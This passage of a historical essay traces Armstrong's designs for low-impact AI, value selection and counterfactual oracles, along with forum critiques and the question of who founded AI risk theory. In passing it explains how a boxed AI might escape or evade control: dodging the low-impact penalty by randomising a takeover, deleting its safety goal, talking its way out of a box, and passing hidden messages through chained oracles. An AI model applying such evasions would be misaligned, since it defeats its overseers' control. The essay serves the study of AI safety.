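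The paper also makes some of the reasoning more careful. According to the 2013 post, a man probably had little impact if nobody can find evidence of him 50 years later. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed that this depends on how you describe him. Nobody can tell today whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, yet the killer had a noticeable impact on London. Their formal version avoids the problem by comparing everything in a slice of the future, instead of looking for one person who fits a description.

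Another footnote distinguishes learning that the AI started from causing it to start. The paper's formulas use ordinary conditional probability, which mixes the two. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that a causal comparison might be better but kept conditional probability for simplicity. This left the paper open to the LessWrong user's later objection about the photon and the half-silvered mirror.

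They also added a general worry that the penalty is not a utility function, because it depends on the AI's own probability estimates. Following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, they argued that an AI whose goal is not a utility function will try to change that goal if it can. Armstrong planned to study what such goals turn into, in the hope of rewriting low impact as a utility function. Until somebody does this, an AI that can modify itself might remove the part of its goal that makes it safe.

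Other changes made the design worse or dropped useful ideas. The 2012 post suggests adding up the differences between the two futures, but the paper's formula for comparing cells uses only the largest difference, so an AI could avoid the penalty by randomising the details of a takeover.

In 2013 Armstrong had also suggested reducing the AI's penalty for what it does through the output channel, whereas the paper removes that penalty completely. Suppose a message would change the world by an amount that normally carries a penalty of 0.8. At a quarter of the usual rate, the penalty would be 0.2, so the AI would send the message only if its value was greater than 0.2. This would give the AI a reason to prefer the less disruptive of two equally useful messages.

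Armstrong described two other variations on the channel that the paper omits. If it were safe to film the AI, the builders could count the video as part of its permitted output, and the AI would not have to hide that it was working. In the other variation, which needs no channel, a constant stream of paperclips flows into and out of the AI's room, and the AI adds a few more. If nobody has counted carefully, the extra paperclips will be undetectable in 50 years, so the AI incurs almost no penalty for them.

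### What readers contributed

The clearest correction to a formula came from Daniel Dewey, whose objection led Armstrong to replace *O*, the AI's message, with *Õ*, the same message produced by random noise. Armstrong thanked him in the November 2013 post. The paper goes back to a plain *O* and has no acknowledgements, so someone who started with the paper wouldn't learn that Dewey had corrected the formula.

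Dewey worked with Armstrong at FHI, so he may have pointed out the problem in conversation rather than online. The 2012 post opens by thanking Christiano, so his help also came before it was published. These contributions were more like academics helping each other with drafts than open discussion on a forum.

Armstrong wrote in 2012 that he was publishing mainly to get help, and asked whether anyone knew of existing mathematical or computational tools that could make his measures rigorous. During the argument about chaos, Christiano suggested trace distance, which physicists use to measure how well the best possible experiment could tell two quantum states apart. He proposed applying it to everything outside the AI's box. He thought chaos would then not produce a large difference, though he said he was not very confident.

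The paper doesn't use trace distance. It mentions finite alternatives to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, including some Bregman divergences, a family of measures from statistics. Three years after Armstrong's request, the paper cited more mathematics but still didn't recommend any measure without reservations.

The argument about chaos may have had more effect on how Armstrong explained the idea. In the 2012 post, he already instructs the AI to estimate the two probabilities separately before subtracting, but only in a note at the end of a section. Christiano commented that the post had said this, "but perhaps not clearly enough". In the paper, Armstrong and Levinstein make chaos part of what they call the fundamental challenge and explain it with the example of a voter whose breakfast swings an election. They don't mention Yudkowsky's objection, but the new emphasis answers it. The rule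 did not change, and the evidence that his objection led to the new emphasis is circumstantial.

Armstrong welcomed other suggestions that never reached the paper, which keeps a single examination at year 50. A reader of the 2013 post proposed a second examination at year 60, so that an AI could not hide its plans at year 50 and let them grow afterwards. Armstrong suggested examining the whole decade between the two. He also proposed making the examiner's data more precise further from Earth, where an AI would find it harder to intercept light that had already escaped.

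A commenter on another copy of "High impact from low impact" generalized the two-AI design. Armstrong's example works because a laser needs two coordinates. The commenter found a way to split between two AIs the answer to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug is safe.

People choose a second, unimportant question that AIs can answer but people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One AI answers this question. The other answers the question about the drug, but reverses its answer if the correct answer to the unimportant question is yes. If the first AI says yes, people reverse the second AI's answer back.

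| Is the drug safe? | Answer to the unimportant question | What the drug AI reports | What people conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | No | Safe |
| No | No | No | Unsafe |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unsafe |

Neither report is informative on its own, but together they give the answer. Each AI plans as if the other's report will be random, so it expects its own report to have almost no effect. The method depends on finding a suitable second question. If people could answer that question themselves, they could tell from the drug AI's report alone whether the drug was safe, and a low-impact AI might refuse to give that report.

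Armstrong called this an "interesting generalisation" and said the next step was to allow more interaction between the AI and the world. The paper took that step by examining whether an AI could apply its idea of low impact to new situations. It left out the commenter's method, which is a pity because that method applies to far more questions than the laser does.

Most comments found problems without offering replacements. *Low impact*, an explanatory article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes Armstrong's early suggestions as "mostly shot down", but calls them progress compared with staring blankly at the problem. Comments could show within days of a measure's publication that it failed. Turning a suggestion into a better measure took more work, and few of the suggestions readers made after publication got that far.

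### Values and counterfactual oracles

Value selection went from forum to paper more quickly. "Cake, or death!" introduced conservation of expected correctness in 2012, and Armstrong extended the rule in June 2014. On 19 June he posted his alternative, compensating the AI for changes to its values. He then combined the rule and its extension in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, which he presented at a workshop at AAAI 2015, a large annual AI conference. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than journals do, so acceptance shows that the organisers found the work worth discussing, but is weaker evidence that they checked it in detail.

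*Corrigibility* (2015), a paper from the same year's workshops, studied the related problem of how to build an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong wrote it together, although Yudkowsky had publicly told Armstrong three years earlier that he was on the wrong track with reduced impact.

One reader's comment on values may have had a more lasting influence than any comment on low impact. In response to "Cake, or death!", the reader proposed treating values as facts that the AI can discover but not change. The 2020 paper on learning a reward function online treats them in much the same way. Armstrong may have remembered the comment, or he and his co-authors may have arrived at the idea independently.

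Most of the public discussion of counterfactual oracles came after *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, the paper that set out the full design. The 2013 companion chapter had already mentioned making an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people, and cited the 2010 report on utility indifference. The paper went through five versions in less than seven months, and no refereed version is known.

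The fifth version of the preprint dates from June 2018, a year before Armstrong's contest, so it lacks two arguments that were later posted on LessWrong. Dai argued that the design is a form of supervised learning, and cousin_it objected that a hostile AI could pass a message backwards through a chain of oracles. Someone who read only the preprint would miss the strongest criticism of the design.

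## Who should be credited

Popular accounts often trace the whole subject of AI risk to Yudkowsky. Armstrong's designs are a fairly good test of that view because he worked at an institute that Yudkowsky did not run but posted on a forum that Yudkowsky had founded, and much of the discussion is still public. If Yudkowsky alone created the theory of AI risk, Armstrong and his colleagues should have been mostly developing Yudkowsky's ideas, but if several people created it, important parts of the designs should come from others, perhaps including parts that Yudkowsky opposed.

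"The theory of AI risk" can mean the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default, or the proposals for making one less dangerous. Armstrong took most of the argument from other people and worked on proposals. His papers and posts are therefore good evidence of who came up with the proposals, but much weaker evidence of where the argument came from.

### One founder or several

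IAI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a biography from a British organiser of philosophy events, makes the boldest founder-centred claim, crediting him with having "founded the field of AI Safety". DT Next's *Doomsdai*, a newspaper profile, places him only "among the first to warn" of the danger, but reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". It also reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. His early help to two leading AI companies doesn't settle who originated the theory, since he could have persuaded Altman with arguments he had learned from someone else.

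The organisations with the most reason to promote Yudkowsky claim less for him. MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as "a founding researcher of the field", and his publisher, Hachette Book Group, calls him "one of the founding researchers" on its page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Short biographies are weak evidence about history, but even his own institute does not claim sole credit for him.

Burden and colleagues (2023) give a collective account in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Their early figures include the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good added that this would be the last invention people needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That condition is close to the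 problem Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took up in 2012. Vinge popularised a related idea, the "singularity", in 1993. Mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, and Yudkowsky's institute later put it in its name.

Burden and colleagues treat most of the thinking before 2000 as speculation and date more rigorous work to the 2000s, when researchers started to describe AIs as rational agents that maximise expected value. Although they present the history as collective, they discuss mainly two researchers from this period, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and credit Yudkowsky's writing with moving the subject towards mathematics and decision theory, the study of rational choice. They also describe Omohundro's argument that AIs with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources.

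Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* divides the history at the same point. It lists Good, Vinge and the computer scientist Bill Joy as commentators in the period from 1950 to 2000, and starts a new period in 2000, when Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran that institute in 2012, looked further back in his timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He quoted a 1949 remark by von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while above that level each machine could build more complex ones and the process could become "explosive". Muehlhauser judged that this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

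Muehlhauser's research also turned up works by Good from 1959, 1970 and 1982, and one by Cade from 1966. According to his index of forum research, *Original Research on Less Wrong* (Muehlhauser, 2012), these had been unknown to people at LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and FHI. They show that other people had related ideas decades before Yudkowsky, but he could hardly have learned from them if nobody around him had read them. Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's essay are better evidence that he drew on earlier work, because people in the field did read them.

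One LessWrong reader objected to how another instalment of Muehlhauser's series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, told this history. It had a section headed "Eliezer Yudkowsky", with a short biography that called him an exceptionally bright child. The reader had laughed out loud at this and thought it premature to elevate him "to the pantheon of history". The reader suggested naming the section after his contributions instead, and said the same about the section on Robin Hanson.

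*The misfit prodigy* puts Bostrom at the centre of the story, though he needed help too. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, told him that James Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford.

### What the 2012 article owes to whom

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom drew a good deal on Yudkowsky in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They cited six of his works, thanked him, and adopted his terms "friendly AI" and "seed AI" (an AI that starts with modest abilities and improves its own design). They also used his role-plays as evidence that an oracle could talk its way out of a box.

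Yudkowsky also gave Armstrong readers. Armstrong announced "Chaining God" on Yudkowsky's mailing list before he had a position at FHI, and his work on low impact and value selection began as LessWrong posts. Without those readers, he might have received much less criticism, and some of the later papers might have been worse or never written.

The same article also supports the collective account. It cites eight works by Bostrom and six by Yudkowsky, but this difference means little because Bostrom co-wrote the article and researchers often cite themselves.

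Credits for particular ideas are better evidence. The article credits Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, with the idea of resetting the oracle after each answer, which Armstrong ranked above the other restrictions on what an oracle could know or remember. It also credits Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, with analysing what happens when an AI discounts the future. At least two contributions therefore came from people other than Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

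The authors thanked thirteen people in all. This shows that several people read drafts or discussed the work, but not what each contributed, which may have ranged from a main idea to small corrections to punctuation.

### Who contributed which idea

Following each idea back to an early source says more than counting names. The table does this for five ideas behind Armstrong's designs.

| Idea | An early source | What Armstrong added |
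|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dangerous AI in a box | Vinge, 1993 | A comparison of many precautions, with Sandberg and Bostrom |
| An AI that only answers questions | Bostrom, who apparently named it, by 2005 | Reward schemes that remove the motive to manipulate readers |
| Forbidding an AI to change the world | Yudkowsky, 2008, as an example of a rule that fails | Ways to measure how large a change is |
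| An AI that learns its values | Yudkowsky, early 2000s | An explanation of why it might avoid a lesson, and rules to prevent this |
| Making an AI indifferent to an event | Armstrong, 2010 | The method itself |

Yudkowsky is an early source for two of the five, so it would be wrong for the collective account to treat him as just one commentator among many. Burden and colleagues describe his early plan for an AI whose main goal was to become friendlier and which would refine its idea of friendliness through experience. Yudkowsky later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. But Armstrong's question about how to stop an AI from interfering with its own learning arises only if someone first proposes that it should learn its values.

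Credit for low impact is harder to divide. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered a rule that every possible action would break, and Armstrong's measures were attempts to repair it. Someone who thinks finding the right problem is the hardest part of research could therefore give Yudkowsky much of the credit.

However, Yudkowsky had raised the rule to dismiss it. When Armstrong tried to rescue it in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky told him he was on "fundamentally the wrong track", while admitting he did not know how to build an oracle either. Christiano disputed the objection, and Armstrong continued anyway.

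Armstrong and Levinstein later presented low impact as an alternative to Friendly AI. They cited Yudkowsky for the plan of spelling out everything an AI must protect, then proposed an approach meant to avoid that task. They owe him something, since they defined their approach by its difference from his. But it is very hard to credit Yudkowsky with creating low impact when he had publicly argued that it would fail.

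### Counting posts

Muehlhauser started his index of original LessWrong research in October 2012, when he headed the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Yet Armstrong has far more entries in it than Yudkowsky. The table counts both men's entries in a copy that Muehlhauser had updated to January 2014. It includes entries that Armstrong or Yudkowsky shared with someone else, and one entry, on tool AI, counts for both.

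| Section of the index | All entries | Armstrong | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| General philosophy | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory, AI architectures and logic | 44 | 13 | 2 |
| Ethics | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| AI risk strategy | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 93 | 30 | 11 |

Armstrong appears in almost a third of the entries and Yudkowsky in about an eighth. The rest come from a wide range of people, including Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it and later won a prize in the oracle contest, with seven entries, and Dai, with four. Two of Christiano's entries are about getting useful work from an unfriendly AI, one by filtering its answers and the other by containing it with cryptography. Both deal with the same problem as the oracle papers, so Armstrong was not the only forum member working on it.

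The index is good evidence that LessWrong was more than an audience for one man, but much weaker evidence of who deserves the most credit. Four of Yudkowsky's entries are series of essays, including his long series on ethics, while most of Armstrong's are single posts. Counting individual essays might put Yudkowsky ahead of Armstrong.

Many of Armstrong's entries also have little to do with his three designs. They include arguments about when humanity will die out, proofs about bargaining, and a check of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Only four are directly about low impact or value selection: "Cake, or death!", the 2012 post on reduced impact and the two from 2013.

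Muehlhauser admitted that he would make "lots of subjective judgment calls" about what was original or significant. One reader pointed out that LessWrong and academic researchers often used different words for the same things, so anyone judging originality would need to know both literatures well. Muehlhauser's only clear rule was to leave out posts that merely summarised earlier work, and his example was Armstrong's summary of utility indifference. The rule is sensible for an index of forum research, but it excludes utility indifference, the method Armstrong reused most often, because he first described it in a report for FHI.

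The name on a post or paper doesn't always show who had the idea. The post "The Blackmail Equation" is credited to Armstrong but explains a result of Yudkowsky's. "Pascal's mugging" is a puzzle Yudkowsky posted on a blog, in which a stranger demands five dollars and makes a wildly improbable threat to simulate and kill a vast number of people if you refuse. Muehlhauser notes that the problem later appeared in a 2009 paper by Bostrom, so anyone who counted only academic publications could wrongly credit Bostrom with it.

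The index also covers only one website, so it leaves out most of Bostrom's work and everything Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere, including *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Readers therefore cannot use it to compare their contributions to the theory as a whole.

### Reading lists and references

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research* for people who wanted to join the institute's research. MIRI published it in November 2014. Soares updated it only lightly after 2015, so it is a useful record of what the institute thought newcomers should know at that time.

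In the section on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it), Soares recommended Armstrong's report on utility indifference and the paper Armstrong wrote with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. He added "Cake, or death!" as background. He also sent readers to Armstrong's posts on reduced impact, saying that nobody yet had a satisfactory way to specify it but that the posts would bring them up to date. Yudkowsky had told Armstrong more than two years earlier that he was on the wrong track, but Yudkowsky's own institute evidently still treated the problem as open.

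For value learning, the guide recommended work by several people outside MIRI. Bostrom and Ord proposed treating possible utility functions as parties in a parliament that vote on what the AI should do. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a long study of how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right. Yudkowsky's research was more prominent in other parts of the guide, such as the section on how an AI can trust a rewritten version of itself.

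Soares's reading list shows what he found useful, but he could be wrong about where an idea came from. He described the June 2014 post "Proper value learning through indifference" as the original statement of utility indifference, and said that Armstrong's paper had superseded it. Armstrong's first report on the method dates from 2010. Soares had worked with Armstrong and still got the order wrong within months, so historians should be careful about relying on such lists.

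LessWrong lists 18 links to "The mathematics of reduced impact" from other posts up to 2019, and all but four appear to come from Armstrong's own posts. The exceptions are Muehlhauser's index, the MIRI guide and two surveys of impact measures from August 2019. The links show that Armstrong kept returning to the idea for years, but they don't show that many other people on the forum developed it.

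Researchers outside the forum cited whichever version they could find. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) credited Armstrong's 2012 post, while Krakovna and colleagues (2018) were able to cite the paper. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) cited a 2015 work by Armstrong, presumably the paper on motivated value selection. They used it and the corrigibility paper as examples of how simple attempts to write down a safe objective can reward unintended behaviour.

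Academic citations show that Armstrong's work had influence beyond LessWrong and that Yudkowsky came to build on some of it, but they tend to omit people who helped in comments and conversations. Armstrong and Levinstein's thirteen references include three works written or co-written by Bostrom and two by Yudkowsky. None of the references is a forum post, so anyone counting them would miss Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply.

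Burden and colleagues explain that an AI indifferent to being shut down may take reckless risks, citing Soares and colleagues. Armstrong invented the method of indifference and was one of that paper's four authors, but the "et al." in the citation omits his name.

### Oxford and Berkeley

On the title page of the low-impact paper, Armstrong lists Oxford's FHI as his first affiliation and MIRI, in Berkeley, California, as his second. He was therefore working with Yudkowsky's institute on the idea that Yudkowsky had criticised. Nobody can sensibly credit the paper to just one of the institutes, so it would be a mistake to replace the story of a lone founder with a contest between Oxford and MIRI.

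By then, people other than Yudkowsky were doing much of MIRI's writing. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* was the main document in a packet that set out the institute's research plans as of January 2015. The packet's other papers dealt with particular problems, and Soares wrote most of them alone or with Fallenstein. The exception was the corrigibility paper, which the two wrote with Yudkowsky and Armstrong, and it is the only one that lists Yudkowsky as an author. He may still have had considerable influence on the rest, since Soares and Fallenstein were working on problems that he had helped to define.

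Later attempts to assign each line of research to one person run into the same difficulty. AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organisations in AI safety, credits "ambitious value learning" to Armstrong at FHI. The phrase usually means learning human values completely enough for an AI to act on them freely. Armstrong did important work on the obstacles to this, but Yudkowsky had proposed something at least as ambitious in 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. AI Watch also lists Yudkowsky as one of four originators of a MIRI research agenda. Whether he looks like a founder or a collaborator depends partly on how the compiler divides the research into agendas.

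Yudkowsky did not create the theory alone. Good and Vinge came before him, Bostrom and Omohundro developed central parts of the argument at about the same time, and Armstrong continued his work on low impact against Yudkowsky's advice. But Yudkowsky supplied some of the problems and terms, and created the places where Armstrong found many of his critics. It is reasonable to call him a founder, as MIRI does, as long as others are credited too.

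MIRI and FHI list the names on their joint corrigibility paper in different orders. Both put Soares and Fallenstein first, but MIRI then lists Yudkowsky before Armstrong, and FHI reverses those two. The difference may only reflect two versions of the paper.
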